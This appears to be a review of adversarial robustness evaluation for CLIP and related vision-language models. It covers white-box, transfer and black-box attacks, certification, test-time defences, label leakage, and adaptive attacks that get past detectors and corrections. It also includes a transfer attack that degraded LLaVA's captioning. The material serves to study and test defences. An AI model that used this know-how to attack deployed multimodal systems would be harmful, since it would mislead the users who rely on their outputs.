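PGD requires white-box access to the model. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that need less access. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model to which they have white-box access, and hopes it also fools the target. In a score-based black-box attack, the attacker queries the target and uses its class scores to guide the search for a perturbation. An attacker who sees only the final label can still search for a perturbation that changes it.

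For CLIP, white-box access is realistic because OpenAI published the weights. This access may also let someone attack larger systems that contain CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images at 4/255 using OpenFlamingo and tested them on LLaVA, which has the same CLIP encoder but a different language model. LLaVA's captioning score fell from 115.5 on ordinary images to 25.5 on these images. A direct attack on LLaVA lowered the score to 3.1.

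With a FARE encoder hardened against perturbations of up to 2/255 in place of its original encoder, LLaVA was not harmed by adversarial images made for OpenFlamingo, and its captioning score was 115.9. But a white-box attack on the same system lowered the score to 31.0. Resisting perturbations made for another model is therefore a much weaker property than resisting an attacker with access to the model being tested.

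An attack can be called "white-box" even when the attacker doesn't know part of the defence. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), the attacker knows CLIP's weights but not the correction that the user applies to each image at test time. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, can give a much lower score.

### Certified bounds

A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but an image that withstands the attack may still be vulnerable, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true value. Certification gives a lower bound by proving, for particular images, that no perturbation below a certain size changes the model's answer.

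The method that scales to large networks is randomised smoothing. It replaces the classifier with a "smoothed" one, which adds random noise to the image many times and takes the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this procedure, and it applies to any underlying classifier. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common class has a probability of at least $p_A > 1/2$, the answer cannot change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

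$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Researchers cannot compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so they estimate a lower bound from a sample, and the guarantee holds with a stated high confidence. If the bound is one half or less, the method returns no prediction.

Nirala and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to CLIP, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. With a ResNet-50 encoder, one ImageNet image took about 67 seconds. The full validation set of 50,000 images would take more than five weeks at that speed, and they certified only every hundredth image. Certified accuracy dropped considerably as they increased the noise, which they attributed to CLIP's training on clean images. A larger certified radius usually requires more noise, so there is a trade-off between radius and accuracy.

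The certified radii are also small compared with the budgets in attack tests. With σ = 0.25 and $p_A$ = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 1/255 can make a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.5, well outside the guarantee. Nirala and colleagues measure the radius after CLIP's preprocessing, which divides pixel values by about 0.27, so a radius of 0.58 there is about 0.16 in ordinary pixel values. They note that guarantees for norms other than ℓ2 shrink as images get larger and become too small to be useful.

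In zero-shot use, every new set of prompts makes a new classifier that needs its own certificates. Even prompt sets with nearly identical text embeddings often gave clearly different values of $p_A$. But the image embeddings don't depend on the prompts, so Nirala and colleagues stored the embeddings of all the noisy copies and reused them. This cut the time for a new prompt to 1.44 seconds per image, with the same guarantee.

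A certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which is slower and usually less accurate than CLIP. It isn't a lower bound on the robustness of ordinary CLIP.

### The usual zero-shot test

Most papers on defences for CLIP test zero-shot adversarial robustness in roughly the same way. Researchers fine-tune the image encoder on adversarial examples from one labelled dataset, usually ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version with 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images. They then measure accuracy on 13 to 16 other datasets, both on clean images and under attack with each dataset's own prompts, and average each score over the datasets.

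The baseline is CLIP without a defence. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the ViT-L/14 model on 13 datasets, and its average accuracy was 73.1% on clean images and 0.0% under attacks of size 2/255. On STL-10, accuracy fell from 99.3% to zero. The only score above zero under attack was 0.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset, so CLIP classified one of the 13,000 correctly.

Smaller budgets are nearly as damaging. In the same study, the ViT-B/32 kept an average accuracy of 0.3% at 1/255. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, also describe 1/255 as enough to make CLIP's predictions collapse, although they report 14.7% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on Caltech101, a dataset of images of common objects.

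A model's score under attack can also be high on a dataset whose classes it can't tell apart. PCAM contains tissue images in two classes, and Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE model scored 50.0% on it when clean and 50.2% under attack. (Robust accuracy can exceed clean accuracy here because they attacked only 1,000 of the images.) A model that gave the same answer to every image would score about 50% under any attack, and that score would raise its average across datasets even though its answers would be useless.

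### One defence, many scores

The TeCoA results at 4/255 show how much the rest of the protocol affects the scores. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) also tested TeCoA at this setting, using AutoAttack on two sizes of CLIP. All scores below are averages over test datasets other than the one used for training.

| Paper | Image encoder | Training data and budget | Test datasets | Attack | Clean | Robust at 4/255 |
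|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 | First two of AutoAttack | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| Waseda and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | Published weights | 12 | AutoAttack | 46.2% | 25.0% |
| Waseda and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 16 | AutoAttack | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* | ViT-B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet, 4/255 | 16 | PGD, 10 steps | 35.6% | 10.0% |
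| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, 1/255 | 13 | First two of AutoAttack | 50.3% | 9.8% |
| Su and Balogh | ViT-B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 | PGD, 10 steps | 35.6% | 8.5% |
| *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* | ViT-B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 16 | PGD, 10 steps | 40.3% | 6.5% |

The first two rows probably describe the same weights, but their averages differ by seven points. Nearly all of that gap comes from datasets that only one of the papers uses. On the ten datasets they share, the averages are almost equal, at 27.8% and 27.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues also include Caltech101, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, on which TeCoA does comparatively well. The last two use ImageNet classes, so TeCoA had already trained on those class names. Waseda and colleagues instead include scenes and food, on which TeCoA scores 16.4% and 9.4%.

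The gap between Schlarmann and colleagues' 31.9% and Su and Balogh's 8.5% seems to come from the size of the network and the way it was hardened. The choice of datasets accounts for only a few points, since the averages on the ten datasets the two papers share are still 29.5% and 9.8%. On pet breeds alone, the scores are 55.2% and 3.7%. The attack can't be the reason either, because Su and Balogh's ten steps of PGD should be easier to withstand than the attacks Schlarmann and colleagues used.

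Results for FARE suggest that both network size and training set-up matter. Trained on ImageNet at 4/255, FARE averaged 32.4% with a ViT-L/14 and 21.9% with a ViT-B/32 on the same 13 datasets, so the smaller network scored about ten points lower. Su and Balogh report 4.1% for a ViT-B/32 version trained on Tiny-ImageNet. Changing the training set-up may therefore lower the score by more than changing the network size, but the test datasets also differ and the Tiny-ImageNet version was trained against a weaker attack.

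The test budget alone has a large effect on the score. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, the original TeCoA checkpoint, trained at 1/255, scores 38.2% at 1/255, 27.1% at 2/255 and 9.8% at 4/255. The same defence can therefore look about four times as strong in a paper that reports only 1/255 as in one that reports only 4/255.

Differences in image size are easy to overlook when comparing robustness scores. Schlarmann and colleagues attack CIFAR images at 32 by 32 pixels, which gives the attacker 3,072 values to change. Waseda and colleagues first enlarge the images to 224 by 224, which gives the attacker 150,528. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* warns that preprocessing significantly affects the scores of fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10.

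Small differences between methods call for some caution, even within one paper. At 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues report average robust accuracy of 32.4% for FARE and 31.9% for TeCoA. With 1,000 images from each of 13 datasets, the standard error of each average is about 0.4 points, so FARE's lead could easily be due to chance.

### Attacks on the text encoder

All these tests leave the text alone. This makes sense when the user writes the class names and a stranger supplies the image, but not if an attacker can edit the captions or labels that a system compares with images. Changing a word or a few letters moves the text embedding, and there is no direct equivalent of 4/255 for text, so a test has to limit something else, such as the number of changed words. (Typographic attacks put their words in the image, so they go through the image encoder.)

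Fu and Zhang's overview lists one defence, MMCoA, that trains both encoders against attacks on images, text or both together. They call joint attacks an open problem, and robust accuracy under the usual protocol does not measure resistance to them.

### Gradient alignment as a supplement

In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) proposed a robustness measure that does not involve an attack. They object to equating robustness with accuracy under one attack protocol, since nobody can anticipate every future attack. An outside auditor may also lack the labelled test data or computing time that AutoAttack needs.

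Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA) uses the same kind of gradient as PGD but computes it only once per image. It makes an edge map of the image and another of the gradient, then scores how well the two match. The idea is that a robust model is sensitive mostly along the outlines of objects, while a fragile one is sensitive in scattered places. Shuffling the positions within the gradient made the scores much less informative, which supports this idea.

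The researchers tested SGA on 38 models, including ordinary classifiers, CLIP-type models and chat systems that accept images. They checked whether SGA ranked pairs of models in the same order as PGD or AutoAttack. Using a few unlabelled public images, it agreed on 83.72% of pairs on average, about nine points more than the best earlier method. Random guessing would agree on half. SGA ranked 14 classifiers in 18 seconds, whereas AutoAttack needed 5.4 hours for a single large one.

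SGA is useful for deciding which models to test properly, but it puts about one pair of models in six in the wrong order. It doesn't provide a robust accuracy figure or a guarantee of robustness, and it can only compare models that share a task and a threat model. It also requires access to gradients, which rules out most closed commercial systems. Wang, Luo and colleagues propose it as a first stage before attacks or certification, and acknowledge that they have no general theory linking alignment to robustness. For now, the evidence that SGA measures robustness is its agreement with the attack-based scores it is meant to supplement.

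## When can a reported adversarial robustness score be trusted?

A robust accuracy score is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Scores are most likely to be inflated for defences that correct CLIP at prediction time, because most of their scores come from attacks on CLIP without the defence.

A similar problem, called gradient masking, has arisen before. A defence can spoil the gradient that PGD follows, for instance by rounding pixel values or adding random steps, so that the attack fails and the model looks robust even though harmful perturbations still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Researchers have since expected each defence to be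 tested with an adaptive attack, which is one built for that defence.

### Defences that act at prediction time

Test-time defences don't change CLIP's pretrained weights, so they avoid the computation needed for adversarial fine-tuning and usually keep most of the clean accuracy. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three families.

The first kind of defence adds a counter-perturbation to the image. The best-known example is TTC (test-time counterattack), from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. TTC looks for a small change to the image that moves its embedding as far as possible from where it started, on the theory that an attack has pushed the embedding into a region where the model misclassifies the image. Before doing this, TTC adds weak random noise to the image and proceeds only if the embedding hardly moves, because the embeddings of attacked images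 are unusually stable under such noise.

Prompt tuning adjusts the text instead. R-TPT, for example, tunes the prompt separately for each image until the model's predictions on altered copies of that image become confident. It then combines those predictions, giving more weight to copies whose embeddings are similar to those of the other copies.

The third family, feature correction, computes embeddings for several noisy or rotated copies of the image and moves the original image's embedding towards their average, or beyond it.

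The costs differ greatly. Su and Balogh timed 1,000 images at 3.6 seconds for plain CLIP, 20.7 for TTC and 916 for R-TPT.

In the usual test, researchers compute adversarial images against plain CLIP and only then switch on the defence. Malik and colleagues do this, and say that TTC, R-TPT and four other defences were tested the same way. Scores vary widely even under this kind of test. For TTC under AutoAttack at 4/255, Malik and colleagues report 23.6%, while *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) reports 8.4%. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports less than 1% in each of four groups of datasets. The datasets and image encoders differ between papers, and TTC's settings may also matter. *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that TTC needs two correction steps for attacks of 1/255 but five for 4/255, and that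 a user doesn't know how strong an attack was.

### ATAC's scores break both limits

ATAC (Augmentation-based Test-time Adversarial Correction), which Su and Balogh introduced in November 2025, is a feature-correction defence. It makes five copies of each image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. Rotation partly undoes an attack, so the copies of an attacked image tend to shift the embedding in the same direction, while copies of a clean image shift it in scattered directions.

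Write $f$ for the embedding of the original image and $f_i$ for the embedding of copy *i*. ATAC computes

$$d_i=f_i-f,\qquad \bar d=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}d_i,\qquad \tau=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(d_i,\bar d)$$

If τ exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces $f$ with $f+7\bar d$, which goes far beyond the average of the copies. Otherwise it leaves the embedding unchanged. (The paper prints $d_i$ with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since that would push the embedding further in the direction of the attack.)

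Su and Balogh tested ATAC on 13 datasets with ten steps of PGD at 4/255. These are the averages and three of the individual results:

| Test data | Plain CLIP, clean | ATAC, clean | ATAC, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 datasets | 62.6% | 60.2% | 80.9% |
| Country211 (where a photograph was taken) | 15.3% | 16.5% | 65.6% |
| Aircraft models | 20.1% | 19.7% | 50.0% |
| Pet breeds | 87.4% | 85.2% | 87.5% |

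ATAC scored higher under attack than on clean images on all 13 datasets. None of the scores under attack can be a worst case, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. On Country211, CLIP with ATAC labels about 16.5% of clean images correctly, but 65.6% after the PGD attack. Its true robust accuracy on that dataset is therefore at most 16.5%.

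ATAC's average score over the 13 datasets also rose with the perturbation budget, from 60.0% at 1/255 to 80.9% at 4/255. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise this way, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

Su and Balogh then raised the budget to 127.5/255, half the brightness scale, on six of the datasets. The average rose to 88.7%, and the score on CIFAR-10 was 98.25%. But with that budget an attacker can turn every pixel of every image the same medium grey. All the images are then identical, and since CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, no classifier could get more than about 10% of them right.

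### The attack gives away the answer

Su and Balogh noticed the anomaly and looked for its cause. An ordinary untargeted attack pushes the embedding away from the text of the correct class in whichever direction is easiest, so the direction of the push contains information about that class. ATAC estimates this direction from the rotated copies and reverses it, which can bring the embedding closer to the correct text than it was before the attack.

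If this is right, ATAC should do worse against attacks that use the correct label less. On the six datasets, with the budget back at 4/255, it did:

| Attack on plain CLIP | Use of the correct label | ATAC's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary untargeted PGD | In all ten steps | 81.4% |
| PGD that stops at CLIP's first error | In fewer steps | 54.1% |
| Moving the embedding as far as possible | None | 37.5% |
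| Steering towards a chosen wrong class | None | 35.4% |

The explanation fits these results well. Su and Balogh add that scores above clean accuracy disappear completely with these other attacks, which is true of the averages but not of every dataset. On textures, ATAC still scored 49.7% against the attack that stopped early, compared with 38.5% on clean images.

All four attacks stay within 4/255, so the lowest score is the closest to the worst case. In the same paper, ATAC's average on these datasets falls from 81.4% to 35.4%, even without an attack designed specifically for ATAC.

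*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports that another defence, DBD, was also more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones in some tests. The paper presents this as evidence that the perturbations encode the direction of the true class. They probably do, but this is a weakness of the attack, and an attacker could avoid it by using a different attack.

### Attacks designed for the defence

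Su and Balogh also built two adaptive attacks on ATAC and ran comparable ones on TTC. The first searches for perturbations that still cause an error after the correction. The second tries to fool CLIP without triggering the correction. The averages over six datasets, at 4/255, were:

| Defence | Attack on plain CLIP | Attack on the corrected output | Attack that avoids the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
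| ATAC | 76.7% | 7.2% | 24.3% |
| TTC | 16.5% | 1.3% | 2.8% |

These are the averages as printed. The individual results for ATAC average 79.7% and 7.7% in the first two columns, and TTC's 1.3% should be 1.1%. With either set of figures, both defences lose about nine-tenths of their measured robustness.

The remaining 7% may still be too high. The attacks took only ten steps, and Su and Balogh report each attack separately. A worst-case score would count an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under both attacks. Every adaptive score is a multiple of 1/240, which suggests a sample of 240 images per dataset. That sample is small, but chance could not explain a drop of 70 points.

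The adaptive test also shrinks ATAC's lead over adversarial fine-tuning. On the same six datasets, Su and Balogh's version of TeCoA averages 6.8% under ordinary PGD, which already attacks the whole defence because TeCoA's defence lies entirely in the model's weights. Against an informed attacker, ATAC therefore leads by about one point instead of more than 70. ATAC keeps much more clean accuracy (60.2% against 35.6% over all 13 datasets), but the comparison uses the weak Tiny-ImageNet version of TeCoA.

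Other adaptive tests are harder to interpret. Kim and Um developed MAC, a defence that applies counter-perturbations to several altered copies of an image. It scored 47.4% under AutoAttack and 17.5% under an attack designed for MAC. They emphasise that MAC still beats TTC, which scored 2.4% under the MAC-specific attack. But R-TPT scored 36.2% under that attack, because it targeted MAC, not R-TPT. A fair ranking would need a separate adaptive attack for each defence.

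An adaptive attack may also cover only part of a defence. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BaP, which edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked images produce a strong signal, then corrects the images it flags. The paper's adaptive attack is designed to fool the edited model while keeping the signal low, and it reduced accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255 from 39.6% to 27.2%. However, the attack's objective does not account for the correction step. In tests of ATAC, attacking the corrected output did much more damage than avoiding the correction, so 27.2% may be well above BaP's true robustness.

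### Label leakage and ReACT-CLIP

In August 2026, Malik and colleagues identified a related flaw in how researchers count successes. Plain CLIP misclassifies many test images before any attack. The usual protocol attacks those images too, pushing them further from the correct class. A feature-correction defence may then reverse the push, overshoot the starting point and reach the correct class. This counts as withstanding the attack, even though CLIP had misclassified the image before it.

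With $f$ for plain CLIP and $g$ for CLIP with the defence, the usual score is the sum of two shares of the test images:

$$\underbrace{\Pr[f(x)=y,\ g(x+\delta)=y]}_{\text{true robustness}}+\underbrace{\Pr[f(x)\neq y,\ g(x+\delta)=y]}_{\text{label leakage}}$$

They measured the second term for two earlier defences, AOM and Defend-CLIP, on 12 datasets with more than 140,000 images. Plain CLIP misclassifies about a third of these images. With the strongest leakage, the defence corrected roughly two-thirds of those errors, and reported robust accuracy reached 85.3%, compared with CLIP's clean accuracy of 66.5%. The same correction fixed almost none of the misclassified images when they had not been attacked, so the attack must have supplied the information.

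The most extreme figures come from unusually strong corrections. At Defend-CLIP's published settings, leakage added 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255 and 0.5 at 16/255. These increases are enough to change a ranking, but they don't account for most of the score.

To fix this, Malik and colleagues attack only the images that plain CLIP classifies correctly and pass the others through the defence unaltered. With this rule, none of the settings they tested for the two earlier defences scored above 66.5%. But the rule removes only part of the problem that Su and Balogh found. An attack on a correctly classified image also points away from the correct class, and a defence can exploit this in the same way. Malik and colleagues count such cases as true robustness, which is reasonable only if the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

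Their own defence, ReACT-CLIP, adapts the strength of the correction to each image. It adds weak noise and then stronger noise, and measures how much further the embedding moves the second time. The larger the relative increase, the noisier the copies that it uses for the correction. It intervenes only if this signal, combined with a measure of how unstable the predictions are, exceeds a threshold. Under the corrected protocol, with ten steps of PGD, it averaged:

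| Budget | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7% | 47.4% | 46.9% | 28.1% | 10.6% |

Malik and colleagues write that a defence cannot become more accurate as the attack grows stronger, but ReACT-CLIP's score rises by 2.6 points when the attack budget increases from 1/255 to 4/255. They explain that weak attacks are harder to tell from clean images, so some go uncorrected. This is plausible, and it means that an attacker with a budget of 4/255 would do better with a weaker attack. Larger budgets also allow weaker attacks, so the true robust accuracy at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 is at most 58.5%.

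All four kinds of attack in the paper target plain CLIP and do not account for ReACT-CLIP's defence. The nearly constant scores therefore show that ReACT-CLIP can recognise and reverse strong attacks on plain CLIP, but not that perturbations of up to 16/255 are harmless to the defended system. Its accuracy could be far lower under an attack that accounts for the defence.

### Does the attacker know about the defence?

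Defenders of the usual test reply that it is realistic. Malik and colleagues describe an attacker who has downloaded CLIP's public weights but doesn't know that a user has added a correction, or which one. Using the usual test also makes their results comparable with earlier work.

Some attackers may well not know about the defence, and a lightweight filter that repairs their images is useful. But once a method is public, an attacker can include it in the attack, and ReACT-CLIP's code is already online. An attacker can also choose a targeted attack without knowing about ATAC, and this reduces ATAC's accuracy to 35.4% on the six datasets. Even a claim of robustness only to attackers who don't know about the defence therefore needs tests with several kinds of attack.

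| Target of the attack | Claim that a high score supports |
|---|---|
| Plain CLIP, with one kind of attack | The defence repairs images from this attack if the attacker is unaware of it |
| Plain CLIP, with several kinds of attack | The same, for a wider range of unaware attackers |
| CLIP and the complete defence | The system withstands the informed attackers tried so far, and its true robust accuracy is no higher than this |

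### Checks for a results table

Some problems are visible in the published numbers, such as accuracy that rises when the attack gets stronger. Nie and colleagues propose CSR, which compares an image with a blurred copy and corrects the image if the two embeddings differ too much. With perturbations limited to 1/255, CSR was more accurate under attack than on clean images on four of 16 datasets, including Country211 (22.9% against 16.6%). Its average accuracy on general object datasets rose from 69.8% under ten steps of PGD at 1/255 to 78.0% under 50 steps at 4/255.

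The row for TeCoA in the same paper is also suspicious. Its group averages come to 43.6% on clean images and 42.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255, whereas Waseda and colleagues, using the same size of CLIP, found that TeCoA fell from 43.3% to 21.8%. Nie and colleagues most likely computed the attacks on plain CLIP and reused the attacked images for every model, which would make TeCoA look far more robust than it is.

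A table can also look consistent and still be misleading. In Su and Balogh's tests, TTC's average falls as expected, from 61.4% on clean images to 38.0% at 1/255 and 19.7% at 4/255, but hardly any of that robustness remains under an adaptive attack. Passing the first three checks below therefore doesn't confirm that a score is sound, although they can expose a bad one.

1. Compare robust and clean accuracy on each dataset, since an average can hide a violation. Small differences may be due to chance or to different samples of images.
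2. Check that accuracy falls as ε grows. At 127.5/255 it should be no better than guessing.
3. Find the lowest score under any attack at the same budget or a smaller one. The true robust accuracy cannot be higher, provided the images are the same.
4. Look up a familiar baseline, such as TeCoA, in another paper with the same encoder and budget. A much higher score suggests a weaker attack or one computed on a different model.
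5. Find out which model the researchers attacked, and whether they also attacked images that it already misclassified.
6. If there is an adaptive attack, check that it covers the correction as well as the detector, and that each rival defence faced an attack of its own.

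## Are models that do well on new domains also harder to attack?

Models that do well on new domains are usually no harder to attack. CLIP recognises drawings and paintings far better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier does, but an attacker with full access to either model can reduce its accuracy to nearly zero. CLIP is often the easier of the two to attack when the attacker has less access.

### A comparison of 204 ImageNet classifiers

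The largest comparison, by Taori and colleagues in 2020, predates CLIP. It tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and collected about a billion predictions. Some of the models had been trained on adversarial examples, specially altered images or much larger datasets. The attacks used 100 steps of PGD and limited either the change to each pixel value, to 0.5/255 or 2/255, or the ℓ2 norm of the whole change, to one of two small values.

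The researchers then checked whether models that withstood attacks or corruptions also had high effective robustness on unaltered images (ρ, the accuracy beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicts). They used the correlation coefficient *r*, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. For the models with a robustness method or extra data, the results were:

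| Unaltered test images | Correlation of ρ with robustness to corruptions | Correlation of ρ with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other explains. On ImageNet-V2, robustness to corruptions explains about 6% of the variation in ρ, and robustness to attacks explains almost none. On ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues found no correlation between ρ and either kind of robustness.

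The correlations are higher on single video frames, especially with corruptions, possibly because video is often blurred and compressed. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on the YTBB frames by 6.3 points, which fits this explanation. But no single corruption or attack predicted ρ consistently across the natural shifts. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur was among the better predictors for new photographs, but models trained on those corruptions gained little on such photographs.

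ImageNet-V2 is a rather insensitive test for a link between the two kinds of robustness. Among accurate models, even the highest ρ was only about one or two points, not much more than the sampling error on 10,000 images. That error could easily hide a weak link. The result does rule out a strong one, at least for the classifiers available in 2020.

### Where adversarial training helped on unaltered images

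Neighbouring video frames differ only slightly, as an adversarial image does from its original, so adversarial training might help models handle them. When Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst frame in each set of neighbouring frames, the adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust.

This is a gain only relative to their low standard accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average relative robustness (τ) of −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which means they did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a large network trained partly on labels predicted by another model, did better without adversarial training. It had high accuracy and a ρ of 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust.

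The evidence from ImageNet-R is more favourable to adversarial training. One model, trained on PGD examples with extra layers to smooth its internal features, had a ρ of 22.7 points. Its τ was +5.7, so it recognised more paintings, toys and other renditions than its ordinary counterpart. The large gap between ρ and τ implies that its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell considerably. AdvProp, which mixes adversarial examples into ordinary training, produced the most accurate model on ImageNet-R among those without extra data, at 57.8%.

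For comparison, combining two data-augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave a ρ of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, and the best model with extra training data reached 29.1. Adversarial training is one of several ways to improve performance on renditions, so a high score doesn't show which one the developers used.

### CLIP and ordinary classifiers on natural shifts

Wang and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to CLIP in 2024. Their benchmark, RoZ, includes seven natural shifts, three synthetic ones and 11 attacks, one of them typographic. For four of the six CLIP image encoders in the benchmark, they also tested a standard model of the same design that had learned from ImageNet's labels. These are the natural-shift results for the ViT-B/16:

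| Test set | Standard ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| ObjectNet | 51.1% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| YouTube-BB video | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| ImageNet-Vid video | 81.8% | 80.3% |

CLIP's advantage is mostly on renditions and sketches. On ImageNet-R, it leads by 27 points despite trailing by 17 on ImageNet. CLIP's ResNets beat the standard models on every natural shift except ImageNet-V2. Wang and colleagues write that this is true of CLIP in general, but its two Vision Transformers also fall slightly behind on ImageNet-A and both video sets. The Transformers' effective robustness is still high, because a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would normally do much worse on these images.

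### The same models under attack

Wang and colleagues ran the attacks on 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, with a budget of 8/255. The attacks cover the white-box, black-box and transfer settings described earlier. FGSM takes a single gradient step, and BIM, a close relative of PGD, takes several. MIM is a version of BIM that carries some of each step's direction over to the next. NES and SPSA estimate the gradient by querying the model with randomly altered images. The transfer attacks used a ResNet-152 as the substitute model.

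CLIP has a lower clean accuracy, so the last two columns give each model's accuracy under attack as a share of its accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set.

| Attack | Standard ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Share kept, standard | Share kept, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, white-box | 16.1% | 6.7% | 19% | 10% |
| BIM, white-box | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1% | 0% |
| NES, black-box | 75.5% | 42.8% | 90% | 64% |
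| SPSA, black-box | 75.6% | 43.5% | 90% | 65% |
| BIM, transfer | 80.2% | 64.6% | 95% | 97% |
| MIM, transfer | 79.3% | 62.6% | 94% | 94% |

The shares are approximate because the 1,000 attacked images may be slightly easier or harder than the full set. Wang and colleagues give CLIP's clean accuracy as 68.4% in another table, which would lower its share under NES from 64% to 63%.

Under transfer attacks, the standard model's lead of about 16 points over CLIP comes almost entirely from its higher clean accuracy. Under NES, the difference in clean accuracy accounts for only about half of the 33-point gap. The rest comes from the attack itself, which lowered the standard model's accuracy by about 9 points and CLIP's by 24.

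Neither model is robust in the worst-case sense. Within the same budget as NES, BIM leaves the standard model with 0.7% accuracy, so that model's 75.5% accuracy under NES measures how hard it is to find a harmful perturbation without gradients. CLIP's harmful perturbations seem easier to find. The smallest perturbation that BIM needed had a median size of about one brightness step (on a 255-step scale) for the standard model and a quarter of a step for CLIP. For NES, the medians were about 24 steps for the standard model and 3 for CLIP.

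### When CLIP came out ahead

CLIP was more accurate than the standard model in at least one attack test. With ResNet-50 encoders, CLIP had 52.3% accuracy on ImageNet under the transfer version of MIM, compared with 47.9% for the standard model, although CLIP had started 16 points lower. This is probably because the attacker's ResNet-152 resembles a standard ResNet-50 more than it resembles CLIP, so its perturbations work better against the standard model.

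On CIFAR-10, whether CLIP or the standard model scored higher depended on the type of network. Under NES, the CLIP ResNet-50 scored 17.7% and the standard one 1.1%, while the CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 61.1% and the standard one 87.3%. Wang and colleagues describe the trends on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as similar, but the ResNet results reverse the ImageNet order. The models also differed in more than their encoders, since CLIP classified CIFAR-10 zero-shot, whereas each standard model had a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labels.

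On CIFAR-10, the standard ViT-B/16 kept 91.1% accuracy under white-box BIM, but the attack seems to have failed. The same model fell to 0% under DeepFool, another white-box attack, and the standard ViT-B/32 fell to 0.8% under BIM. Any average that includes the 91.1% makes the standard models look more robust than they are.

Comparing CLIP models with one another gives a partly positive answer to the question of this section. Three of them use the ResNet design at increasing sizes, and their accuracy on renditions rose together with their accuracy under NES:

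| CLIP encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Under NES, 8/255 | Under white-box BIM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 60.5% | 30.5% | 0% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 66.3% | 72.6% | 37.6% | 0% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 70.7% | 79.2% | 49.0% | 0% |

The share of clean accuracy that the models kept under NES also rose, from 51% to 69%. Larger CLIP models may therefore be both better on new domains and harder to attack with a limited number of queries. But this is a sample of only three models, and the improvement disappears when the attacker has access to gradients.

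### Synthetic shifts and training data

CLIP's strength on drawings did not carry over to artificially altered photographs either. On ImageNet-C, the CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 43.9% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for the standard model. CLIP also kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy, 64% compared with 71%.

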